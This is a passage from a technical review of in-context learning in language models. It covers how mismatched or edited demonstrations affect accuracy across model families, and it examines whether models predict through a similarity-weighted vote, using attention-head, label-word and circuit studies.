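They also swapped the queries, testing the same prompts on edited sentences. Now the edited demonstrations match the queries and the ordinary reviews are the ones from elsewhere:

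| Model, on edited queries | No demonstrations | 32 original | 8 of 32 edited | 32 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.6 | 48.0 | 51.9 | 88.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.6 | 62.6 | 77.5 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.1 | 37.3 | 85.2 | 99.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 89.1 | 80.2 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 58.2 | 39.2 | 24.6 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5 | 46.1 | 66.2 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 96.7 | 99.7 | 99.8 |

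On the edited queries, 11 of the 15 models did worse with 32 correctly labeled ordinary film reviews as demonstrations than with no demonstrations. Edited sentences help most models on these queries, so they are not especially harmful in themselves. Negation seems to matter because the two kinds of input differ in it and the correct answer depends on it. The smallest Gemma-4 and Qwen3.5 models are exceptions. They got worse as the demonstrations came to match the queries, and Qwen3.5-2B, at 15.8% accuracy, was reliably giving the wrong answer.

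With original reviews as demonstrations, Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B scored 46.0% and 45.3% on the edited queries, and their scores varied by less than a point across 100 different prompts. A model that gave every sentence the same label would produce similar results, so these two seem to have stopped distinguishing between the classes.

Label proportions, which Qiu and colleagues do not report, may also have contributed. Editing reverses every label, so a prompt with 20 positive and 12 negative reviews becomes one with 12 positive and 20 negative. *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?* (2023) describes how models become more likely to predict the most common label in their demonstrations. The neutral facts can't rule out this effect, because that control changed only the inputs. But a skew is unlikely to be the whole cause of the losses on ordinary queries, since the unedited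 prompts scored close to 100% and would have had an equal skew toward the other label.

### Altered examples near the query

The edited reviews do different amounts of harm in different places. Qiu and colleagues describe this with a weight wᵢ for each demonstration, which stands for its influence on the answer, with all the weights adding up to 1. The total influence of the edited examples is then

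m = sum of wᵢ over the edited demonstrations

If every example counts equally, m is the fraction of examples that were edited. If the last half of the prompt has 80% of the influence, editing that half gives m = 0.8 and editing the first half gives m = 0.2.

For Llama-2-7B, the end of the prompt did count for more. With 28 of 32 examples edited, it scored 72.9% when the edited ones were scattered at random and 58.1% when they came last. Qiu and colleagues conclude that small models are especially sensitive to the most recent part of the prompt, but their full results don't support that as a general rule. Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, did best with the edited examples last. With 24 edited, it scored 97.1% in that order, 94.9% when they were scattered and 83.4% when they came first. Qwen2.5-3B, also with 24 edited, did worst when they came first.

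The format may be part of the reason, since Llama-2 received the prompts as raw text and the other two in their chat format. Position hardly affected the large models, so it isn't safe to assume that a mismatched example does the most harm next to the query.

### Distracting facts in logic and maths problems

The other two tasks use a different kind of edit, which adds irrelevant material to the demonstrations but keeps their reasoning and final answers the same. The logic demonstrations gained distracting statements, such as a fact about Bob beside one about Alice, and their premises were reordered. The maths demonstrations gained useless numbers, such as the weight of some marbles in a question about how many there are. The queries stayed unchanged.

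For logic, each prompt had eight demonstrations with worked reasoning. On the easy problems the edits made next to no difference. On the hard ones, Qwen2.5-14B scored 56.5% with no demonstrations, 74.5% with eight clean ones and 67.6% with eight edited ones. The edited examples were worse than the clean ones but still preserved 11 of the 18 points that demonstrations had added. Llama-3.1-8B went from 53.0% to 57.8% with clean examples and to 51.9% with edited ones, so it lost the whole gain, which had been small. The largest recent models lost very little: Qwen3.5-27B scored 87.1% with clean examples and 86.6% with edited ones. (Qiu and colleagues state these drops as percentages of the clean score, so their "9.3%" for Qwen2.5-14B is a drop of 6.9 points.)

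The maths tests used only the Llama-2 family, with 16 demonstrations. On the complex problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 50.5% to 28.2% when all the demonstrations contained irrelevant numbers, while the scores of the 13- and 70-billion models did not fall. On the simple problems, the 7- and 70-billion models lost 9.4 and 6.4 points, and the 13-billion model gained slightly, within the variation between runs. Neither set has a zero-shot score, so it is unclear whether the 7-billion model would have done better without any demonstrations.

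Across the three tasks, a correct but altered demonstration is usually worse than an unaltered one. It is worse than no demonstration mainly where the model hardly needed one.

### Domain, adversarial and dialect shifts

Qiu and colleagues altered their inputs using one recipe per task. Hatanpää, Smith and Kumar (2025), in *On Distributional Robustness of In-Context Learning for Text Classification*, studied three shifts that might occur in practice. In a domain shift, the demonstrations and queries cover different subjects or come from different kinds of source, like the kettle and film reviews. In an adversarial shift, either the demonstrations or the queries are designed to mislead models. In a dialect shift, the demonstrations and queries are in different varieties of a language.

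On several text classification tasks, with six families of open models, correct demonstrations drawn from a different kind of input gave significantly lower accuracy than demonstrations from the queries' own distribution. Accuracy also fell as the researchers added more of these demonstrations, whereas extra examples usually help or at worst stop helping. Prompts with no demonstrations and a written description of the target inputs could recover the accuracy of matched demonstrations.

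The decline as demonstrations are added makes sense if they supply two kinds of information at different rates. A model needs only a few examples to pick up the label words and layout, as the early levelling-off in Min and colleagues' scores suggests. After that, each example from the wrong source mostly adds misleading evidence about what the query's input looks like. This explanation is an inference from the two sets of results, and neither study tested it directly.

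### Strings longer than any in the demonstrations

Models already know sentiment analysis and similar tasks from pretraining, which makes it hard to tell how far a rule learned from one kind of input carries over to another. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (De Wynter, 2025) therefore avoids ordinary language. It starts from a definition in learning theory, under which a learner that has seen examples from a distribution P has learned the task only if its error also stays low on inputs from other distributions Q. This requirement distinguishes learning a rule from picking up patterns specific to one sample.

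The study uses nine formal tasks whose inputs are mostly strings of symbols. The models had to decide, for example, whether a string of ones and zeros has an even number of zeros, whether one string is the reverse of another, or whether a list of moves leads out of a maze. The study tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5-MoE) with up to 100 demonstrations per prompt, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

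A random process generated the strings symbol by symbol. The demonstrations always came from the same process, and the queries came from five versions of it. The largest difference between the probabilities in the demonstration and query processes, δ, was 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. De Wynter fitted a straight line to accuracy as δ grew. The average slope was −0.6, or −0.4 for prompts that contained only demonstrations. These slopes seem to be in points per step from one test set to the next, since that fits the reported spread of the scores. If so, prompts with only demonstrations lost less than two points between the closest and the furthest queries.

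Chain-of-thought prompts, whose demonstrations include worked steps, were the most sensitive. Their average slope was −1.4, and GPT-4o's was −2.7, a loss of about 11 points over the whole range. De Wynter concludes that such prompts are effective but make the model depend on the distribution it has seen.

Two features of the set-up weaken this conclusion. First, in most of the tasks a larger δ also meant longer inputs, which are harder whatever the demonstrations look like. The average string grew from 86 characters to 567 in the reversal task, where accuracy fell most steeply, but stayed at 17 or 18 in the even-zeros task. Even conventional classifiers trained on 2,000 examples got worse on every shifted task they were tested on except the even-zeros one. Second, no condition paired long demonstrations with long queries, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mismatched demonstrations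 from the effect of harder queries.

The other problem is with the worked steps, which in the pattern-matching task go through the string one character at a time, with three or four short sentences for each. The models could write at most 1,024 tokens, so with a long string they could reach that limit before giving an answer. When de Wynter left out the answers that a program could not read, the sensitivity of chain-of-thought prompts became hard to spot, as one would expect if many of the failures were unfinished or garbled answers.

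The small slopes for the other prompts aren't strong evidence of robustness either. Eight of the nine tasks are yes-or-no questions with about equal numbers of each answer, and no combination of model and prompt averaged more than 58%, counting unreadable answers as wrong, so scores had little room to fall. Performance depended far more on the number of demonstrations. Accuracy with demonstrations alone rose by about eight points at each step from 2 to 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the best scores usually came at 50 or 100.

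De Wynter also tested GPT-4o with demonstrations that all had the same label. When the prompt included a written description of the task, the model averaged 63%, compared with 62% with mixed labels. Demonstrations that share one label therefore need not hurt a model that can get the rule from another source.

### Demonstrations from a different world

Mismatched demonstrations also clearly help in some cases. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, used a puzzle about a hidden map, a grid of, for example, four squares by four with a fruit on each square. The model sees only a walk through the grid, written as a list of 48 to 80 fruits in which each fruit is next to the previous one on the map. It then sees a few pairs, such as "lime" to "fig", which are two squares apart in one fixed direction. Finally,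 it gets a new fruit and has to name the one two squares away in the same direction, which requires working out the map from the walk.

Models solve these puzzles poorly when they see only one map. Matsutani and colleagues put complete solved puzzles before the query, each with its own walk, pairs and answer. The fruits were arranged differently in each solved puzzle, so their locations there were no help with the query. Accuracy still rose as the number of solved puzzles increased from zero to 32, in three Qwen3 base models and on all five map shapes, though the gains levelled off. It also rose when the solved puzzles used a differently shaped map from the query's. Across the whole study, the improvement appeared in nine models from seven families.

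To find out why, Matsutani and colleagues examined the models' hidden states. A simple classifier could read the layout of the query's map from them about equally well with and without solved puzzles in the prompt, so the models were building the map in either case. Erasing the map information made the correct answer less probable, and this drop, compared with the effect of erasing something unrelated, was larger when the prompt contained solved puzzles. The models had apparently learned from the demonstrations how to use information they already had. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may come from shortcuts, such as ruling out fruits that could not be the answer.

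They also report gains on more practical tasks, always with demonstrations from other "worlds": web pages from other sites, other board positions in Othello, and grid puzzles with other rules in ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI result is the weakest. The models solved too few puzzles for a count of solutions to be informative, so the score is the share of squares with the right colour. Copying the input grid unchanged scores 51% on the first version of the test and 57% on the second.

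Much simpler models also tolerate a mismatch between the demonstrations and the query. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained small networks from scratch to infer a linear function from example pairs in the prompt, and they could still do so when the examples and the query had different distributions. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, found that transformers handled mild shifts in this task better than a simpler kind of network, but that both performed poorly under severe ones.

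A linear function shows when a shift should matter. Suppose the rule is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the model has to infer w₁ and w₂. Examples with small values of x₁ and x₂ determine both weights as well as examples with large values do, so a learner that assumes the rule is linear can still answer a query with large values. But if x₂ is 0 in every example, the examples contain no information about w₂, however many there are, and the model can't reliably answer a query with a large x₂. Demonstrations can therefore look quite unlike the query as long as they exhibit the part of the rule that the query depends on.

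*Task-Related In-Context Learning* covers a related case, in which the permitted labels in the example set overlap only partly with those of the queries, or not at all. It reports that such a set can still be useful if it is related to the target task and a method first selects the relevant examples.

### Which shifts do harm

Distance between embeddings is a poor guide to how much the edits hurt accuracy. By cosine similarity, the edited SST-2 reviews were closer to their originals than the edited complex maths problems were to theirs (0.919 against 0.878). Yet the maths edits did not lower the accuracy of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, while the review edits lowered the larger model's accuracy by 12 points. A similarity search would not have caught the harmful examples either. When Qiu and colleagues ranked the reviews with BM25, 93% of the top eight for a query were the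 same before and after editing.

Theory gives distance a larger role, but only in an upper bound on error. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) prove such a bound for in-context learning in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*. It depends on the degree of distribution shift, the model's general ability to learn in context, and how sharply the error can change between the test prompt and prompts like those in pretraining. Because the bound only limits how large the error can be, a large shift can still be harmless, as with the fruit maps.

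A better sign of trouble is a pattern that gives the right answer in the demonstrations and the wrong one on the queries. For example, the rule that a sentence containing "wonderful" is negative gives the right label for every edited rave review but the wrong one for every ordinary rave review. The neutral facts contain no such pattern, and most models largely ignored them. In the fruit puzzles, the one pattern that all the solved examples share is working out the map and then taking two steps, which is what the query requires. On this view, someone choosing demonstrations should ask what shortcut would get them all right and whether it would also work on the new inputs.

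The effect of mismatched demonstrations also depends on how well the model does without examples. In sentiment analysis, models have nothing to gain from examples, so a misleading cue can only lower accuracy, whereas on the hard logic problems even distracting examples taught most models something useful. The falling accuracy in Hatanpää and colleagues' study fits this if their models could already do the classification tasks well, as models generally can.

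How much the mismatch hurts depends more on the model's size and age than on any property of the shift. Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B gained from ordinary reviews as demonstrations even when the queries were edited reviews. Qwen2.5-32B lost 42 points in the same setup, though edited demonstrations had barely affected it on ordinary queries, so a model that handles the shift in one direction may not handle it in the other.

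A few matching examples can undo most of the harm. Replacing 8 of the 32 ordinary reviews with edited ones raised Qwen2.5-32B from 37.3% to 85.2% on edited queries and Qwen2.5-72B from 80.2% to 99.0%. Llama-2-7B gained only 4 points from the same change and needed nearly all of the examples to match.

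## Explanation one: the model weights demonstrations by similarity

Eight matching examples among 32 restored the performance of some of Qiu and colleagues' models, and in long prompts, 20 near neighbours of the query gave most of the benefit of similarity search. Both results make sense if a model gives more weight to demonstrations that resemble the query. Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, turned this idea into a formula and looked for it inside GPT-J.

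### A weighted vote

In their account, each demonstration votes for its own label, and its vote counts in proportion to how similar its input is to the query:

ŷ = Σᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ) / Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

Here x is the query, and xᵢ and yᵢ are the input and label of demonstration i. K is a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The formula adds up the similarities for each label separately and gives each label its share of the total. Statisticians call this method kernel regression, and it dates from 1964.

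Suppose a film prompt has three demonstrations whose similarities to the query are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, with the labels positive, negative and negative. The share for "positive" is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.64, so the answer is "positive" even though most of the labels are "negative". Flipping the nearest label to "negative" lowers that share to 0, while flipping the farthest label to "positive" raises it to 1.1 / 1.4 = 0.79. A wrong label therefore changes the share in proportion to its input's similarity to the query. If all three inputs were equally similar to the query, the original labels would give "positive" a share of 0.33, which is its frequency in the prompt.

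The prediction also depends on how fast similarity falls with distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, K = exp(−d²/h²), where d is the distance between two inputs and h is the bandwidth. With h = 1, distances of 0.32, 1.10 and 1.27 give the similarities in the example. Halving h raises the share for "positive" to 0.99, so the model practically copies the nearest label. Doubling h lowers it to 0.41, close to the label frequency, as if the model were mostly counting labels.

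### Why a network might compute it

Han and colleagues start from a simplified picture of pretraining text that they take from Xie and colleagues. A hidden process moves through a series of unseen states and emits a token at each one, and every task corresponds to a different starting state. An ideal reader of such text would infer the answer to a prompt by Bayes' rule, which is the basis of the rival account. The theorem of Han and colleagues limits how far the weighted vote can be from the ideal reader's probabilities. With probability 1 − δ, the largest gap for any label is about

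η²ε_θ + √(ln(4m/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of demonstrations and m the number of possible tokens. The second term shrinks as the prompt gets longer. The first doesn't, because ε_θ measures how much the statistics of the task's text differ from those of the pretraining text (η limits the size of the matrices involved). The further a task is from the pretraining data, the worse the vote may approximate the ideal answer.

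The guarantee is weak for prompts of ordinary length. With 50,000 possible tokens and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.69 for 16 demonstrations and falls to 0.1 only at about 760 demonstrations. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a limit of 0.69 rules out very little.

Han and colleagues also use the first term, ε_θ, to explain why unrelated inputs lowered the scores of Min and colleagues' models. But ε_θ compares the task with the pretraining data, and the unrelated inputs were ordinary news sentences, which are probably common in that data. A simpler explanation is that when no demonstration resembles the query, the similarities carry no useful information, so the vote depends on how often each label appears.

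In the theorem, K compares two matrices that summarise what each input implies about the text that follows it, so two inputs count as similar if they would have similar continuations, whatever their wording. "A tender, funny film" and "I left the cinema smiling" share no important words, but a model may predict much the same text after both.

The link with real networks is attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which calculate their weights separately. For the current token, a head computes a vector q, which engineers call the query (unrelated to the query in a prompt). For every token it can attend to, it computes a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Its output is

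Σᵢ vᵢ exp(q·kᵢ) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ)

Attention has the same form as the vote, with vᵢ in place of the label and exp(q·kᵢ) in place of the kernel. If earlier layers have stored a summary of each demonstration in its key, a single head can compute the vote. Calculating the ideal answer directly would take a chain of matrix multiplications that grows with the number of demonstrations, but a network has a fixed number of layers.

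Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* that a transformer can perform Gaussian kernel regression exactly, by specifying weights that do it. When they trained transformers on synthetic regression problems, the attention scores correlated strongly with the Gaussian kernel. These results show that transformers can weight demonstrations by similarity, but they don't establish that models trained on web text work this way.

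### The vote in GPT-J

GPT-J has 28 layers with 16 heads each. For each of these 448 heads, Han and colleagues used the largest attention weight from the final token to any part of demonstration i as K(x, xᵢ) and calculated the vote. On SST-2, the vote from the best head, in layer 17, matched GPT-J's prediction for 89.2% of the sentences and the correct label for 86.4%.

That is far above the 50% expected by chance with two balanced labels, but picking the best of 448 heads after seeing their scores inflates the figure. When Han and colleagues used one head for all six of their datasets, its vote matched 62 to 82% of the model's predictions.

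They also calculated votes with similarities from two ordinary sentence encoders. On SST-2 these votes were right 50.3% and 52.3% of the time, no better than the neighbour vote in the KATE experiments. In the same comparison, GPT-J scored 80.5% and the vote from its best head scored 78.9%. So if GPT-J does predict by such a vote, it uses its own measure of similarity, in which two reviews are close when they express the same sentiment. The attention weights correlated, though only weakly, with how similar GPT-J's next-token predictions were for the two inputs on their own.

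The reported results for natural language inference are inconsistent. The best head's vote has an accuracy of 97.4%, GPT-J has an accuracy of 38.3%, and the two agree on 62.8% of items. If the vote is wrong on only 2.6% of items and agrees with GPT-J on 62.8%, GPT-J must be right on at least 60%. The figures may come from different test items, but they are not evidence for this explanation.

### Induction heads

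To test whether attention causes the predictions or merely matches them, researchers disable parts of the network. Much of this work concerns induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If a text contains A followed by B and later A again, an induction head predicts B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains why this takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about A into the position of B, so a head in the second layer can find B by looking for a token that follows an A.

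*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) proposed these heads as the main source of in-context learning. A literal induction head would not help much with the film prompt, because the query review has not appeared before. The vote would need a looser version that finds similar earlier reviews and copies their labels.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which output a compact encoding of the task. They removed selected heads by replacing their output with its average in 12 models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks with 10 demonstrations. Removing induction heads at first seemed to hurt performance. But when they left the strongest function-vector heads in place, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads in the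 models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance much more, and the difference grew with model size.

The 2022 paper reached a different conclusion partly because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads do matter for that measure in most of Yin and Steinhardt's models. The choice of tasks may also put copying at a disadvantage, since Yin and Steinhardt describe the target output as absent from the prompt, and a vote among the demonstrations' outputs can't produce an answer that none of them contains. For such tasks, heads that encode the task fit the rival account better. The two kinds of head are related, since many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training.

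### Label words as collection points

In classification, the answer is one of the label words in the prompt, and the model relies heavily on those words. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Label Words are Anchors*, studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J on four datasets, mostly with one demonstration per class. They suggest that the early layers move information about each demonstration into its label word, and the later layers move it from the label words to the final token.

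To test the gathering step, they stopped the label words from attending to any earlier text. Blocking this in the first five layers changed the models' predictions considerably. Blocking it in the last five layers, or blocking other words instead, made little difference. For the collecting step, they have only a correlation. In the later layers, the attention that the final token gave to each label word predicted the model's answer with an AUC of nearly 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adjusting those attention weights with a few learned multipliers raised GPT2-XL's accuracy by 16.7% on average, which suggests that the weights influence the answer.

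Template words, such as "Article:" and "Answer:", also collect information from the demonstrations. In *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the final example attend to only some of the tokens in the demonstrations, always including the labels. Hiding the content words lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy by 3.8 points from 70.7%, while hiding the template words lowered it by 32.8 points. On a news dataset, hiding the template words lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 0.9%. These words contain no information about any particular article, so their vectors must have picked up information from the surrounding text by the time the model uses them. This may be partly why a consistent format helps.

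Fewer studies intervene on the voting step. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, used sentence classification with "foo" and "bar" as labels and found that intervening on 1% of the heads cut accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. When the prediction changed from "foo" to "bar", these heads attended less to the "foo" positions and more to the "bar" positions. Yu and Ananiadou conclude that the values carry the labels, while the queries and keys measure how similar the final position is to each demonstration.

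### What the heads compare

Gao and Gao (2026) traced this process in much more detail in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, using the base models Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts had up to 12 labelled sentences from two classes, such as pleasant and unpleasant experiences, mostly with arbitrary labels. They changed one part of a prompt, copied selected internal vectors from the changed run into the original run, and measured how much the answer shifted.

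The measure is the margin, the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats. Each additional nat makes the right label about 2.7 times as likely relative to the wrong one.

Each label token stores both its own label and the class of the sentence before it. About 20 heads in the middle layers write the class there. About 90 heads in the upper layers then compare the query's class with the stored classes, which they read through the label tokens' keys, and copy the matching labels, which they read through the values. Disabling 20 of these upper-layer heads in Qwen3-4B lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had no measurable effect.

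Only the class of a demonstration seemed to matter. Replacing one sentence with a sentence of the other class, while keeping its label, moved the answer by 2.87 nats. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class moved it by 0.08. In the vote, K is therefore close to a yes-or-no comparison of classes, and a sentence's subject and wording have almost no effect. This may not hold for other prompts, since these were built so that only the class determined the label.

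The readers' attention follows the vote formula, except that the first token of the prompt also receives attention. That token receives most of the attention when there is nothing worth copying, which is the case when no label occurs twice. The models found the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The ordinary vote has no such threshold. The formula also failed when Gao and Gao moved from 12 demonstrations to 18, because a head's total attention to the matching labels hardly grew as more of them appeared.

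### Bias toward the most common label

When the demonstrations are all about equally similar to the query, the vote depends on how often each label appears in the prompt. Several studies have found a bias toward the more frequent label. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) reports that a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights was heavily biased toward whichever class had more demonstrations. *BiasICL* (2025) kept the number of demonstrations constant and increased the share with a positive label, in tasks such as detecting a collapsed lung in X-rays. The vision-language models' rate of positive answers rose almost linearly with that share.

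A gradual, straight-line rise fits a vote in which the similarities vary from query to query, because some queries then switch earlier than others. If the votes had equal weights and the model always picked the label with the larger share, its answers would all switch at once when the labels reached half and half.

The strength of the bias depends on the model. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measured it on SST-2 with four demonstrations and found it smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. In *How Robust are LLMs to In-Context Majority Label Bias?*, some open models were about 90% robust to skewed labels, but robustness varied widely between models and tasks, and more detailed instructions improved it. The similarity-weighted vote doesn't include instructions, so it can't explain that improvement.

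Similarity weighting can't explain an asymmetry in label bias either. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the balance of "Yes" and "No" in the examples given to Llama-3.1-8B, which had to accept or reject another model's answers to questions about videos. The resulting bias was directional, not symmetric. In a pure vote, swapping the two labels would swap their shares, so something other than the count must favour one of the words.

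### Four cases

The vote doesn't account for what the model learned about the task in pretraining. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, treat that knowledge as a separate factor, asking both whether the prompt contains an example similar to the query and whether the model recognises the task. They tested eight models with 1.6 to 40 billion weights.

To detect recognition, they decoded the hidden state of a label word at every layer into a ranking of the whole vocabulary and looked up the rank of a word that names the task. The score is the highest 1/rank across the layers. In a prompt that pairs France with Paris and Germany with Berlin, "capital" ranked first in the hidden state of "Berlin" at layer 17, so the score was 1. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the two cities, the score fell to 0.

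By this test the models recognised the tasks of naming capitals, naming the colours of objects, and classifying sentiment in SST-2. They did not recognise the tasks of classifying question types in TREC or emotions in a set of chat messages. This division is rough because it rests on one short prompt per dataset in Llama-2-7B, and because the SST-2 prompt did not clearly produce the word "sentiment", so the researchers accepted "positive" at the label "negative" instead.

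| | Model recognises the task | Model doesn't recognise the task |
|---|---|---|
| Similar example in the prompt | uses pretraining, and the neighbour's label where that falls short | copies the neighbour's label |
| No similar example | relies on pretraining | tends to repeat the first label in the prompt |

Zhao and colleagues tested the extreme case of similarity, on tasks the models could recognise, by putting the query itself among six demonstrations. When its label was correct, accuracy generally rose, though it fell slightly in the two Llama-2 chat models. When its label was wrong, accuracy dropped below that of a prompt with no similar example. Smaller models tended to give the wrong label, while larger ones tended to give the answer they knew from pretraining. When a prompt labelled "lime" as "gold" and then asked about "lime", the final token in layer 20 of Llama-2-7B gave more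 attention to "gold" than to any other label, as a similarity-weighted vote would.

Lu and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, with larger models following flipped labels more readily. The two results are compatible because all the labels in their prompts supported one new rule, whereas a single lime labelled "gold" among correct colours looks like a mistake.

When the model recognised the task but no demonstration resembled the query, one demonstration did much better than an instruction alone, and further ones added very little. Random labels also had little effect, as in Min and colleagues' experiments. Zhao and colleagues argue that every demonstration gives the same hint about the task, so one is nearly enough.

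**When no example is similar and the model doesn't recognise the task.** The models did worse with one demonstration than with only an instruction. With one demonstration per label, they most often gave the label of the first demonstration. On a news dataset with eight labels, six models chose that label in 25 to 46% of cases, compared with 12.5% for an even spread.

The scoring method may partly explain the poor result with a single demonstration. A prediction counted as correct only if the right label was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary. The instructions listed all the labels, but a single demonstration contains only one, so the model had to guess the others.

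The similarity-weighted vote best describes cases where a demonstration closely matches the query but the model doesn't recognise the task. Zhao and colleagues included the query itself, with a wrong label, among 12 demonstrations. The models often copied that label, and the largest almost always did. Larger models are presumably better at finding the matching example, and they have no knowledge of the task that would contradict its label.

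The effect of a wrong label on a demonstration similar to the query thus depends on whether the model has another source for the answer. So label errors do the most harm when retrieving similar examples for a labelling scheme the model does not know, which is also where retrieval helps most.

### Correct neighbours with the opposite label

A demonstration similar to the query can mislead the model even if its label is correct. For example, Zhao and colleagues used "The actor's performance is truly mesmerizing", which is positive, and "The actor's performance is truly forgettable", which is negative. They gave models a paraphrase of the query, a lookalike with similar wording but a different meaning, and a random example, each repeated three times with its own meaningless label. The models gave the lookalike's label far more often than the random example's, and only somewhat less often than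 the paraphrase's. So wording does matter in some settings, though it didn't in Gao and Gao's prompts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, provoked the same error with true statements. GPT-2 completes "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis", but it answers "basketball" when the prompt first repeats "Rafael Nadal is not good at playing basketball" enough times. The smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers, needed two repetitions, the 24-layer version needed eight, and the 36-layer version needed 11. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to depth, and their theory of simplified transformers supports this, but the deeper versions of GPT-2 also have more weights.

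The vote also fits the losses caused by Qiu and colleagues' edited film reviews. Unless K reflects the negation in them, a query containing a rave review gets most of its votes from edited reviews labelled "negative". The neutral facts aren't similar enough to any review to dominate the vote.

A model's training influences how readily it copies. *Contrast Matters* (2026) compared ways of fine-tuning models (training them further) with examples in the prompt. When all the examples were similar to the target, the model kept a stronger tendency to copy their labels blindly than when the examples were random or deliberately mixed. A model may also keep a tendency to copy even when it answers correctly. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) found attention heads that favour an answer copied from the prompt. Their effect was as large late in training as it was much earlier, although they had less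 control over the output by then.

### What the vote doesn't explain

If the model takes a vote, the order of the demonstrations should make no difference, because a sum is the same in any order. But order does affect predictions, which Han and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. *Calibrate Before Use* reports that nearly 90% of GPT-3's predictions were negative when the prompt had three positive demonstrations followed by a negative one. Based on the label counts, most should have been positive.

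The bias doesn't always favour the end of the prompt. In unfamiliar tasks, Zhao and colleagues' models favoured the first label. Gao and Gao found that the readers do attend more to recent labels, and that about two dozen other heads counteract this by lowering the score of the latest label. Disabling those heads left Qwen3-4B biased toward whichever label came last. Even with them active, reordering the demonstrations moved the margin by more than a nat on half of the prompts. These effects can be added to the vote as extra weights for position, but the formula doesn't predict them.

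The vote also leaves the hardest part of the task to the kernel, K. A vote based on sentence encoders is at chance on SST-2, where the models do well. The explanation works only if K compares the inputs by sentiment, as GPT-J's best head seems to do. But a network that can tell which reviews share a sentiment has already done most of the sentiment analysis, and the vote only attaches the label words. The formula can't describe how the model came to group the reviews that way, and it doesn't cover zero-shot prompts, which have no demonstrations to vote.

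Results with random labels are the most serious difficulty for this explanation. If the model predicts by a weighted vote over the demonstrations' labels, randomizing those labels should reduce accuracy to about 50% on a two-label task, but GPT-NeoX stayed far above that on SST-2. Han and colleagues concede that the theory covers only part of what the models do and has to be combined with knowledge from pretraining.

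Li and colleagues' simplified transformers suggest one way of combining them. In their theory, each layer performs a step of gradient descent, which adjusts a set of weights w to fit the demonstrations, and the starting weights w₀ represent what the model remembers from pretraining. Write the labels as +1 and −1. For squared error, one step of size a gives the prediction

w₀·x + a Σᵢ (yᵢ − w₀·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x)

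The first part is the prediction from memory. The second is a sum over the demonstrations, weighted by the similarity xᵢ·x, of the difference between each demonstration's label and the prediction from memory for it. Suppose the prediction from memory for a glowing review is 0.8. Before weighting, the label +1 contributes only 0.2, because it is close to the prediction, and the label −1 contributes −1.8.

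With random labels, the contributions for that review average −0.8, exactly enough to cancel the 0.8 from memory. On average, modest steps therefore shrink the answer toward zero without changing its sign, so the prediction stays right. With flipped labels, the average is −1.8, and enough demonstrations or steps will push the answer past zero. This matches the gap between the random-label and flipped-label tests. It also suggests why labels matter more on unfamiliar tasks, where w₀·x is close to zero and the answer has to come from the demonstrations.

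Gao and Gao measured such a split in real models. They ran the same prompts with meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", and then with those labels swapped. Half the sum of the margins from the two runs measures the influence of the demonstrations, and half the difference measures the influence of word meaning. The two influences were about equal in all three models, at 2.7 to 2.9 nats for the demonstrations and 2.2 to 2.7 for word meaning, so swapped labels left the models close to undecided. The influence of word meaning did not pass through the heads that look up labels. In Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights, both influences grew with size, but that of the demonstrations grew faster, and the margin in favour of the swapped labels rose from −0.03 to 1.05 nats. Lu and colleagues had seen the same trend in accuracy but could not look inside the models.

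## Explanation two: the model infers the task from the whole prompt

Treating the answer as a vote among the demonstrations leaves out what the model learned in pretraining, but in Gao and Gao's experiments, the ordinary meanings of the label words affected the answer almost as much as the demonstrations did. Xie and colleagues propose that a language model learns many tasks in pretraining, uses the whole prompt to infer which one it is facing, and answers accordingly.

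### An average over tasks

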